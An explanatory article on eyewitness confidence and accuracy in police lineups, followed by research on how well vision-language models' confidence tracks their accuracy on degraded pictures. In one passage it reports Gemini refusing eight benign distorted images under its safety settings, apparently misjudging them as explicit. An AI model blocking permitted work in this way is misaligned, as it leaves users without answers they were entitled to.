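Police may ask the customer to pick the thief out of a set of photographs as well as describe him. The customer saw the thief from near the door at dusk and knows this was a poor view. Psychologists disagree about how well witnesses adjust their confidence for a poor view. If witnesses adjust fully, those with weak memories will seldom claim to be sure, but will usually be right when they do. If they don't, a witness who says "I'm sure" is less likely to be right after a poor view than after a good one.

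### Lineups, fillers and what the police control

In a *lineup*, a witness looks at several faces, usually in photographs, and says whether the culprit is among them. One face belongs to the suspect, who may be innocent. The others, usually at least five, belong to *fillers*, people who look similar and whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but nobody will go to prison for it. Courts mainly want to know how far to trust a witness who picked the suspect, so researchers often report

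suspect identification accuracy = guilty suspects picked ÷ (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

In an experiment, the researchers know who the culprit is and leave him out of some lineups. If they haven't named one of the six faces in these lineups as the innocent suspect, they count a sixth of the picks as picks of an innocent suspect.

Psychologists call the conditions that the police control *system variables*. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) lists five that make a lineup "pristine". The lineup contains only one suspect, and he doesn't stand out. The police tell the witness beforehand that the culprit may not be in it. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect, and records the witness's confidence as soon as the witness chooses. If the police found the suspect through a sketch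 or a camera still, the fillers (the other people in the lineup) have to resemble that picture too, or the suspect will stand out even if he is innocent.

Distance, light, viewing time, stress and the delay before the lineup are *estimator variables*. Nobody can improve them after the crime, and a court can only estimate how much they weakened the witness's memory.

### The 2017 claim

Wixted and Wells reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that when a pristine lineup is the first test of an adult's memory, a high-confidence pick of the suspect is usually at least 95% accurate. They argued that this could also hold after a poor view, but acknowledged that how a poor view affects the link between confidence and accuracy needed more study.

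Several American courts had been telling juries the opposite, partly because of an unsuitable statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Early studies typically found a correlation between 0 and 0.20, and a 1995 review found 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone. But the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose half of all witnesses are 85% confident and half are 95% confident, and each group is right exactly that often. The correlation is only 0.17, even though a juror could rely on every witness's stated confidence.

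### The constant likelihood ratio account

*The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification* (Semmler, Dunn, Mickes and Wixted, 2018) offers an explanation, drawn from older theories of recognition memory, of why confident answers stay accurate after a poor view. In this account, each face produces a signal in the witness, which is stronger the better the face matches the memory. A good observer says "I'm sure" at a fixed likelihood ratio rather than a fixed signal strength, and so requires a stronger match when the memory is weak.

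In the simplest case, the witness sees one face, which is equally likely to be the culprit's or an innocent person's. Suppose signals from innocent faces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and signals from culprits' faces follow the same distribution shifted up by d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means a better memory. A random culprit's face gives a stronger signal than a random innocent face 92% of the time at d′ = 2, 76% at d′ = 1, and 64% at d′ = 0.5.

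For a signal of strength x, the likelihood ratio in favour of the culprit is

LR(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

An observer who wants a ratio of at least k therefore needs a signal of at least

x = ln(k)/d′ + d′/2

With equal base rates, a ratio of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% probability that the face is the culprit's. Setting k = 19 gives the moving cutoff in the table. The last column shows the results for an observer who keeps the cutoff suited to a good view.

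| d′ | Cutoff at LR 19 | Culprits' faces that pass | Accuracy above this cutoff | Accuracy if the cutoff stays at 2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.47 | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.44 | 0.7% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 6.14 | fewer than 1 in 100 million | 95% | 78% |

Accuracy exceeds 95% at d′ = 2 because most faces that pass have a ratio well above 19. At d′ = 0.5, a perfect observer would almost never be sure.

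Confident answers also become rarer as the view gets worse if the cutoff doesn't move. With the cutoff at 2.47, the share of culprits' faces that pass falls from 32% to 7% and then to 2.4%. So witnesses may seldom be certain after a poor view even if they haven't adjusted their standards. It is better evidence of adjustment if the few who are sure remain accurate.

The formula also predicts that as memory gets worse, the cutoff for a tentative answer will fall while the cutoff for a confident one rises. For a tentative answer, an observer who names a face as soon as it is more likely than not to be the culprit's uses k = 1, so the cutoff is d′/2, which falls from 1 to 0.5 as d′ falls from 2 to 1.

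A real lineup is more complicated because the witness compares several signals. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* treats a six-person lineup containing the culprit as five draws from the innocent distribution and one from the culprit's. In a lineup without him, it draws all six from the innocent distribution. In the basic version, the witness considers only the face with the strongest signal and identifies that person if the signal passes the lowest cutoff.

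### Robberies in Houston and a simulated crime

Wixted and Mickes (2025) give the most detailed recent defence of the account in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. They compare 348 lineups from robbery investigations in Houston with an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 people saw a simulated crime from 10, 60, 110, 160 or 210 feet.

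Nobody knows which of the Houston suspects were guilty, but we can estimate accuracy from the filler picks. With high confidence, witnesses picked a suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times. If the lineups were fair, an innocent suspect attracted no more picks than any one of the five fillers beside him. Even if all 17 filler picks came from lineups without the culprit, witnesses would have picked about 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 innocent suspects. That is about 5% of 71, so the suspect picks were about 95% accurate or better. Wixted and Mickes estimated about 97% for equal base rates, using a full signal detection model.

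The same model estimated that only 35% of the Houston lineups contained the culprit. When Wixted and Mickes tested it on the experiment's data, mixing lineups that contained the culprit with lineups that didn't, its estimates were fairly close to the true shares (for example, 45% when the true share was 50%).

The estimate depends on the lineups being fair. Critics suggested that innocent suspects may have matched the witness's description better than the fillers did, or that witnesses may have already seen a suspect's picture on social media. Researchers had checked the first possibility by giving the descriptions to 48 people who hadn't seen the crimes, and these people picked out the suspects no more often than chance. Wixted and Mickes also refitted the model so that innocent suspects could attract more picks than fillers, and found no sign that they did. With only 348 lineups, this test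 could have missed a modest bias.

In Ayala and colleagues' experiment, the culprit is known, so accuracy can be calculated directly. The table shows the accuracy of high-confidence picks of the suspect, those rated at least 90 out of 100. The last column converts the figures to the base rate estimated for Houston by multiplying the odds by 35/65.

| Viewing distance | Accuracy if half the lineups contain the culprit | Accuracy if 35% do |
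|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 feet | 98% | 96% |
| 110 and 160 feet | 96% | 93% |
| 210 feet | 89% | 81% |

At 10 feet, 33% of participants (more than 400 people) picked a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% (33 people) did. As the account predicts, the lowest estimated cutoff moved down with distance and the higher ones moved up. Witnesses evidently adjusted, but at 210 feet not enough to keep accuracy where it had been. Wixted and Mickes accept that people adjust imperfectly, and they leave open what happens when d′ approaches 0.

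The Houston data can't settle that question. The estimated d′ was 2.93 for lineups that showed all the faces together and 2.03 for lineups that showed them one at a time, so these witnesses remembered the robbers quite well on average. They did so even though many had seen a weapon and most were identifying someone of another race, both of which usually weaken memory. Police may mainly show lineups to people who say they had a good look, which would leave out the witnesses with a poor view, who matter most to the dispute.

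### What a filler pick shows

Giacona and colleagues (2021) had read the Houston data differently, concluding that poor viewing conditions make even confident witnesses less accurate. They sorted the cases by seven conditions, such as light, clarity and length of view, and called a view poor if at least two were bad. When witnesses made a high-confidence pick, they chose the suspect rather than a filler 87% of the time after a good view and 71% of the time after a poor one.

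Wixted and Mickes object that this measure doesn't give the probability that a confidently chosen suspect is guilty. Their counts from the experiment show the difference. When participants saw all the faces together, they made 483 high-confidence picks:

| Person picked | Number |
|---|---|
| Culprit | 414 |
| Filler | 60 |
| Innocent suspect (estimated) | 9 |

Of the 483 picks, 423 (88%) were of the suspect, and 414 of those 423 (98%) were correct. The other 60 picks were of fillers. They lower the first percentage but are left out of the second, because the police would have recognised them as mistakes.

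The same reasoning applies to Giacona and colleagues' figures. If 29% of confident picks after a poor view landed on fillers, at most a fifth as many, or 5.8%, would have landed on innocent suspects in a fair six-person lineup. Dividing by the 71% that landed on suspects gives an error rate of at most 8%, so accuracy was at least 92%. For a good view, it was at least 97%. Wixted and Mickes found a close match in the experiment, where 73% of picks at 110 and 160 feet landed on suspects and accuracy was 96%.

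A fair lineup matters more after a poor view, though. If an innocent suspect attracts twice as many picks as each filler, the minimum accuracy for poor views drops from 92% to 84%. Giacona and colleagues' measure is also legitimate, because it shows how often a confident witness picks any wrong person, including a filler. At 210 feet, almost half of the high-confidence picks were of fillers, and only about half were of the culprit. Accuracy for suspects was 89% largely because most of the mistaken picks were of fillers.

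### When memory is almost gone

Two other experiments tested much weaker memories. Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) showed 3,762 people a simulated crime from 3, 10 or 20 metres. At 3 metres, d′ was 1.58 and high-confidence picks of the suspect were about 97% accurate. At 20 metres, d′ was 0.29 and these picks were 63% accurate, though only 19 people, 1.6% of that group, made one.

Wixted and Mickes reply that with so few confident picks, a handful of careless participants could have a large effect on accuracy. The number of innocent suspects picked is estimated as a sixth of the confident picks from lineups without the culprit, so an accuracy of 63% among 19 picks means about seven innocent suspects and about 42 confident wrong picks. The same calculation for 3 metres gives about 22. Since the researchers assigned people to distances at random, carelessness should have been about as common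 in both groups, so it could account for roughly half of the 42 at most. These numbers are rough because Wixted and Mickes partly read them off graphs. Still, confident mistakes rose, when they should fall if witnesses become strict enough.

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality headsets to show 1,055 participants a staged theft in which two men took a woman's bags in a park. The participants were 485 children aged five to eight, 357 children aged nine to 13, and 213 adults. The thieves were visible for 6 seconds in one version and 34 seconds in the other. Participants then saw a lineup for each thief, one with the culprit and one without, and rated their confidence from "very unsure" to "very sure".

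Memory was poor in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66. When children were very sure, their picks of the suspect were about 56% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. The older children reached about 70%. Adults were very sure of a pick only eight times in 426 lineups, and all eight picks were fillers. Eight picks are too few to estimate accuracy. The adults' reluctance to be very sure fits the constant likelihood ratio account, but a perfect observer with equally poor memory and a strict cutoff would hardly ever have been sure, and the eight adults' high confidence was unjustified.

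The experiment doesn't show how a short view compares with a long one, because the longer version didn't produce significantly better memory. Moore and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results, including the resolution of the headset video, the presence of two thieves, and the distractions of a realistic scene. Headset resolution would be a fault of the experiment, but distractions and a second thief are common in real crimes. The results for children are weak evidence about adults, since young children tend to be overconfident in general.

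Field experiments with live targets suggest that identifying someone can quickly become difficult as viewing distance increases. In *The masked villain*, participants of all ages correctly identified an unmasked person in 69% of lineups that included him when they had seen him from 5 metres, 34% from 12.5 metres and 17% from 20 metres. Random choice would have given 12.5%. High confidence was still associated with greater accuracy, but Moore and colleagues cite the study as one in which confident witnesses fell short of high accuracy under some conditions.

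The two sides also disagree about where confidence comes from. In the constant likelihood ratio account, people sense how weak their memory is and raise their standards for being confident. Moore and colleagues point to evidence that people rely partly on beliefs about their memory, which may be mistaken. In one experiment, answering easy or hard questions before a lineup changed what witnesses thought of their memory without changing how well they told faces apart. A witness who believes that frightening events are unforgettable could be sure of an identification for that reason alone.

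The evidence supports courts giving weight to a witness's first, confident pick from a fair lineup across a wide range of ordinary views, and much less weight if the witness could barely see. Nobody has established how poor the view must be before courts should discount such a pick. Moore and colleagues add that, in practice, no one can measure d′ for a single witness. The police may know that the customer stood six metres away, but not how much the customer remembers.

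### Why the first statement is the best one

In July 1984 Jennifer Thompson was raped by a stranger.

At a trial in 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton as her attacker, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. According to Wixted and Wells, when she first looked at a set of police photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police told her she had done well. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely sure from the start.

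In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. It raises accurate witnesses' confidence less, so the two groups become harder to tell apart. It also changes how confident witnesses remember being before the remark, so a court can't learn their original confidence by asking them later.

Feedback can raise a witness's confidence even when it is unintentional and unspoken. In one experiment, researchers told some lineup officers which face was the culprit's, although the culprit was not in any of the lineups. Witnesses who picked that face were more confident than witnesses whose officer expected no particular face. All the officers believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

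A second lineup causes a separate problem, because the first has made the suspect's face familiar and the witness may not be able to tell whether the familiarity comes from the crime or from the photographs. Cotton, for example, appeared in a photo lineup and then in a live one. In the one-face example with d′ = 2, suppose an earlier test adds 1 to the signal from every face it included, guilty or innocent. With the cutoff still at 2.47, the share of culprits' faces that pass rises from 32% to 70%, and the share of innocent faces rises from 0.7% to 7%. Witnesses are now sure more than twice as often, but their accuracy when sure falls from 98% to 91%.

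Asking for confidence too early doesn't work well either. Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, showed people faces for three seconds each and asked how likely they were to recognise them later. These forecasts predicted accuracy less well than the confidence people reported during the recognition test. An officer will learn less by asking the customer at the scene whether they would know the man again than by asking how sure they are when they choose from the lineup.

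A witness's first statement of confidence also has limits. *Convicting with confidence* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) points out that a witness's memory can change before any official test, for example if a shop assistant sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper and then picks him from a lineup. The paper also cites research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

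They also dispute a common argument from wrongful convictions. Wixted and Wells state that most people later cleared by DNA evidence had first been identified with low confidence. Garrett examined 161 of the trials, and in 34 of them (21%) witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. Other trials revealed different problems, such as a witness who had earlier picked a filler, but only four cases had a full recording of the identification. The initial confidence of most of these witnesses is therefore unknown, so the cases can't show that confident first mistakes are rare.

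A witness's first statement still has some value after a flawed procedure. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, note that even in unfair lineups, confident witnesses are more accurate than hesitant ones, although less accurate than confident witnesses in fair lineups. Low confidence at the first test is a warning that the identification may be wrong, however the police ran the test.

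### Other judges of poor evidence

The mathematics of the moving cutoff doesn't depend on memory, so it applies to anyone who compares a damaged trace with a possible source. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, applies it to examiners who judge whether a particular gun fired a cartridge case. He proposes testing each examiner on comparisons with known answers to measure their accuracy at each level of confidence. But a record built on fresh cartridge cases would overstate accuracy on corroded ones if the examiner kept the same cutoffs. The record would remain valid if the examiner raised the standard for a confident match in line with the likelihood ratio, which requires enough experience with corroded cartridge cases to know how misleading they can be. Albright expects experienced examiners to manage this but says it still needs testing. His supporting evidence comes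 largely from eyewitness studies, so the dispute over very poor views affects his proposal too.

Face recognition programs with a fixed threshold are like the observer who leaves the cutoff at 2.47, which is why ArcFace's threshold failed on the smallest faces. Someone has to measure how scores change at each level of damage and adjust the threshold to match.

The witnesses' 95% accuracy doesn't carry over to a program comparing two photographs, because it depends on the lineup as well as the witness. A mistaken pick in a lineup can land on a filler, whom police already know to be innocent, instead of on the suspect. If all six faces in Ayala and colleagues' lineups had been suspects, the 483 confident picks would have been right 414 times, or 86%, instead of 98%. When police show a witness only the suspect, confident identifications are about 80% accurate, according to Wixted and Mickes.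 There are also no fillers when someone asks a program whether the shop still and one photograph of a neighbour show the same man, so any mistaken match falls on the neighbour.

Unlike a witness, a model can compare the same two pictures again in a fresh run without any familiarity left over from the first attempt, as long as the new request doesn't include the earlier answer or a comment on it. This avoids one source of contamination, but the second answer still depends on the same pictures.

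A model also has no viewing experience to monitor. The customer may remember that the light was bad, that the thief kept his head down, or that the view lasted only a few seconds, and can be less confident as a result. An AI system that receives only the police sketch has none of these memories. If the customer told the artist, "I hardly saw his nose," the model can take that into account only if someone passes the remark on with the sketch.

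## Getting a usable confidence signal from a model

An estimate of how far to trust a model's answer has to come from its output or its internal calculations. Developers have four main ways to get one:

| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | ordinary access to the chatbot | a few extra words per answer |
| Average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | access to those probabilities | almost nothing |
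| Sample several answers and measure how much they differ | a way to recognise answers that mean the same thing | often 10 to 20 extra answers |
| Train a program to predict errors | answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and often access to the model's internal values | labelling and training, and sometimes extra runs per answer |

### Asking the model

Users can ask any chatbot to rate its confidence as a number, and they can read the result directly. But the number is generated text, and it may not depend on the quality of the picture.

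Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested this by damaging pictures with random noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They used GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. They asked 36 ordinary questions, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 that required counting, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

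On the ordinary questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of damage. The gap was wider on the tricky questions and grew more steadily. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly spotted a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added, it answered that nothing was unusual, again with 95% confidence.

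The models declined to answer some questions about badly damaged pictures, and Borszukovszki and colleagues recorded no confidence for those questions. On the ordinary questions, GPT-4 Vision declined blurred pictures much more often than the other two models and also had the lowest ECE on them, so part of its advantage may come from answering fewer hard cases. Gemini declined eight times because of its safety settings, although none of the pictures was explicit. It had probably misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. A tester could easily have counted these policy refusals as abstentions.

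Some later models did better on undamaged pictures. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compared stated confidence across a range of models and tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can work with an image while they reason, had lower calibration errors than models that reason only in text or simply follow instructions. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, and on MathVista:

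| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVista: accuracy | MathVista: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasons with images) | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini (reasons with images) | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 (reasons in text) | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 (follows instructions) | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |

The four models' accuracies on MathVista differ by less than four points, so most of the difference in ECE there comes from how confident they were. Xuan and colleagues couldn't establish why o3 and o4-mini did better, because both were closed models from one company.

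The models also received the same problems once as images and once as text. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from these models having to read the information from a picture.

A better prompt can help a little. Xuan and colleagues first asked the model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then asked the real question and told the model to take that rating into account. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE with images from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could account for about half of the drop in ECE.

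*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that telling open models to reason step by step didn't consistently improve their calibration on questions about medical images. Asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each did help, but in Xuan and colleagues' test the same technique slightly increased the larger Qwen model's expected calibration error (ECE).

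### Averaging token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote:

c = (1/T) Σ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token in position t, and x is the picture and the question. The calculation needs no extra runs, but developers can do it only if they run the model themselves or its provider supplies the probabilities. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) could get these probabilities from only two of six commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

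Averaging token probabilities can hide doubt about a single word. Suppose the model writes "The jacket was navy" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.50, counting each word as one token. The average is 0.865, although the model gave "navy" only an even chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.48, which is closer to the probability of "navy", but the product shrinks with every extra token, so longer answers tend to score lower. Having the model reply with a single word or the letter of an option largely avoids both problems.

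Token probabilities can also become useless as a confidence signal when a model reasons before answering. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) examines these probabilities for eight models on damaged inputs. When the models answered directly, their confidence fell as the damage spread, but much more slowly than their accuracy. When they reasoned step by step first, six of the eight were at or near 100% confidence regardless of the damage. This is likely because once the written reasoning ends with "so the jacket must be navy", "navy" is almost certain to come next, whatever the picture shows.

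### Stated and internal confidence on degraded photographs

Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers from two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about two billion parameters. The models named the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous altered the photographs in six ways that resemble faults in phone pictures: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and shrinking followed by enlargement. Each alteration had three levels, so with the unaltered originals there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

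Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its accuracy was at least 87% in every condition except the most severe low light, which reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. There, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while stated confidence was still 0.87. The table shows how well each signal separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones:

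| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy compression | 95% | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavy motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavy shrinking and enlargement | 92% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Heavy glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
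| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence detected errors well until the pictures became very dark. In severe low light, average confidence fell by only 0.057 while accuracy fell by 0.77, and the AUROC of 0.62 was statistically indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75).

In five trial requests to state its confidence, SmolVLM gave a usable number only once. Its internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, though several results were indistinguishable from chance. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC was 0.54.

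Some of the best results come from conditions with very few errors. With 99 right answers and one wrong one, the AUROC is the share of right answers with higher confidence than the wrong one, apart from ties. Ferdous calls the gap between the two signals on unaltered photographs statistically robust, but one mistake is little evidence of how the model's other mistakes would look. The conditions with seven or eight mistakes are better evidence, and internal confidence was still clearly the better signal in them.

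Ferdous also tried *temperature scaling*, which adjusts every confidence value with a single setting learned from examples. On unaltered photographs, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time but stated about 90% confidence, so the fitted temperature of 0.50 raised its confidence. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same setting raised confidence that was already far too high, and ECE increased from 0.650 to 0.756.

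The study has only about 100 items per condition, all from one collection of food photographs, and the damage was artificial. Ferdous used one prompt per model, which may partly explain why Qwen2-VL's stated confidence hardly varied. The models were tiny, and larger ones may not fail at the same level of darkness. But the failure matters for a shop camera at dusk, because a confidence threshold would have let most of the wrong answers through. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of an image before passing it to the model.

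### Sampling several answers

To measure confidence by sampling, a developer asks the same question several times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. If seven of ten answers are "navy" or "dark blue" and three are "black", the developer can use the share that agree, 70%, as the confidence. *Semantic entropy* instead groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

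Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The ten answers about the jacket have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and ten identical answers would have zero. This measure counts "navy" and "dark blue" as the same answer, while token probabilities treat them as competing answers.

Byun and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from eight open models. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points, and larger models were no better calibrated. The gap for Qwen3-VL was 30 points with two billion parameters, 34 with eight billion and 30 with 32 billion. Sampling generally gave better calibration than asking models to state their confidence, but it didn't always rank answers better. On open-ended questions, sampling had an AUROC of 0.764 for InternVL3-8B, against 0.614 for stated confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, stated confidence did better, at 0.710 against 0.643.

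Repeated sampling varies the choice of words, but the model receives the same picture each time. Its image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, called *visual embeddings*, and every answer depends on them. If the embeddings represent an ambiguous bag as clearly a pouch, all ten answers will be "pouch", and the entropy will be zero even if the answer is wrong.

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, looked for this effect in wrong answers about deliberately misleading pictures. They measured how strongly the model's internal representation of each picture pointed to particular words. The sampled answers varied when the representation was vague, as they should when the model is wrong, but mostly agreed on the wrong answer when it was sharp. Adding faint noise to the pictures with sharp representations made the answers vary more. The researchers took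 the representation from the model's final layer, after the language part had processed it, so the experiment doesn't prove that the image encoder alone was overconfident.

Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, therefore changes the picture as well as the random choice of words. It works as follows:

1. The model gives its main answer from the original picture.
2. The program makes ten copies of the picture, each with different faint noise, and samples one answer from each.
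3. It groups answers with the same meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group.
4. It calculates the average difference in meaning between the typical answers, giving more weight to larger groups.

The final score is

U = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(aₖ, aⱼ), summed over all pairs with k ≠ j

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, aₖ is its typical answer, and d is a language model's rating of how much two typical answers differ in meaning. If seven noisy copies produce "navy", three produce "black" and d is 0.9, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.38. A higher score means the main answer is more likely to be wrong.

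Some earlier methods also reworded the question. Huy and colleagues keep it fixed because rewording moved the model's combined representation of picture and question more than four times as far as the noise did, so varied answers might reflect the wording rather than an ambiguous picture.

They compared the signals on A-OKVQA, a test of questions that require both a picture and general knowledge. The table gives the AUROC for each:

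| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.580 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
| Average token probability | 0.612 | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.798 | 0.792 |

Average token probability did worse than stated confidence for four of the five models, the opposite of what Ferdous found. One possible reason is that Ferdous's models chose among four short names, while in free-form answers the average is more likely to obscure a low probability on the uncertain word. Developers shouldn't assume that internal confidence is the better signal without testing it on their own model and type of question.

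Most of the new method's advantage comes from adding noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, noise raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761, and the new measure of spread added another 0.022. The benefit on misleading pictures varied by model. Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.650 on one collection, while Gemma 3's barely changed, from 0.660 to 0.665.

The method detects answers that a small change to the picture would overturn, but it may not detect missing information. If compression has removed a stripe from the thief's jacket, the ten noisy copies will lack the stripe too, and the model may answer "plain" every time. Huy and colleagues tested ambiguous and misleading pictures, so their results don't show how well the method works on dark or heavily compressed ones.

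*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares eight methods across 12 models on questions about medical images. It finds that confidence signals are least reliable where accuracy is lowest, which suggests that every method may have trouble with questions beyond a model's ability. When the testers hid the correct option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but uncertainty barely changed.

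### Training an error predictor

Developers can also train a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict errors from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A simple linear probe uses the values inside the model while it processes a question:

P(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal values, training sets the weights w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe can detect signs of trouble that don't appear in the model's answer, but only if its training examples contain them. A probe trained on clear photographs may not have learned to detect the internal values that occur when a face is too dark to recognise.

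A probe may also need to run after the model has begun to answer. Kim and Moon applied a linear probe before their models started solving problems and found little information about which kinds of task each model was unusually bad at.

Byun and colleagues trained a predictor on two signals, the model's confidence and a measure of whether its answer depended on the image. The second signal comes from altering the image and checking whether the model's output changes. An answer that stays the same may have come from the model's expectations. Across eight models, the predictor raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. However, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence on closed questions, AUROC fell from 0.558 to 0.547.

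Another option is to train the model itself to give better confidence. Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added noise to the parts of a picture that held the answer and found that accuracy fell sharply while internal confidence stayed stable. They then trained a model on pairs of original and noisy pictures with this reward, alongside others for accuracy and format:

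R = α tanh(β ΔC) ± C

C is the model's confidence on the original picture, scaled to a standard range. Training adds C to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. ΔC is how much confidence falls when noise hides the evidence, and α and β control how strongly that fall counts. The noise has to cover the evidence, because if it covered an irrelevant corner, the reward would train the model to lose confidence for no good reason.

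*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and for its reasoning. It combines them with a harmonic mean, which falls closer to the lower score than to the higher one. A model that is 30% confident of what a still image shows and 90% confident of its reasoning gets a combined confidence of 45%, compared with 60% for an ordinary average. The separate scores would also let a user see when a better picture might help.

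### Evidence on the models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 appear to measure how well confidence in each answer matches accuracy on degraded pictures. Findings about older and smaller models can't replace such tests, because both accuracy and confidence may have changed.

Kim and Moon's November 2026 study covers other recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it measures their forecasts of how well they will do rather than their confidence in each answer. Each model saw three example questions with pictures at one level of damage, then estimated how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. This is like asking a witness at the scene whether they would recognise the thief later.

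Of 25 open models, 23 overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy. They often predicted a drop to zero, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much better forecasts, but the average drop in other models' accuracy still predicted their results slightly better, by two points for GPT-6.1 Terra and three for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer choosing a model for low-quality images may therefore learn more from published results on similar models than from the model's own forecast.

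Kim and Moon also tested whether token probabilities indicate which kinds of task a model does better or worse on than other models' performance would suggest. They used a correlation that is zero when a signal contains no such information. For GPT-6.1 Terra, it was 0.49 with token probabilities and −0.45 with the model's own forecasts. For GPT-6 Luna, it was 0.78 and −0.03. This supports using token probabilities with newer models where available, but the test was about kinds of task, so it doesn't show that token probabilities can identify a wrong answer about one dark photograph.

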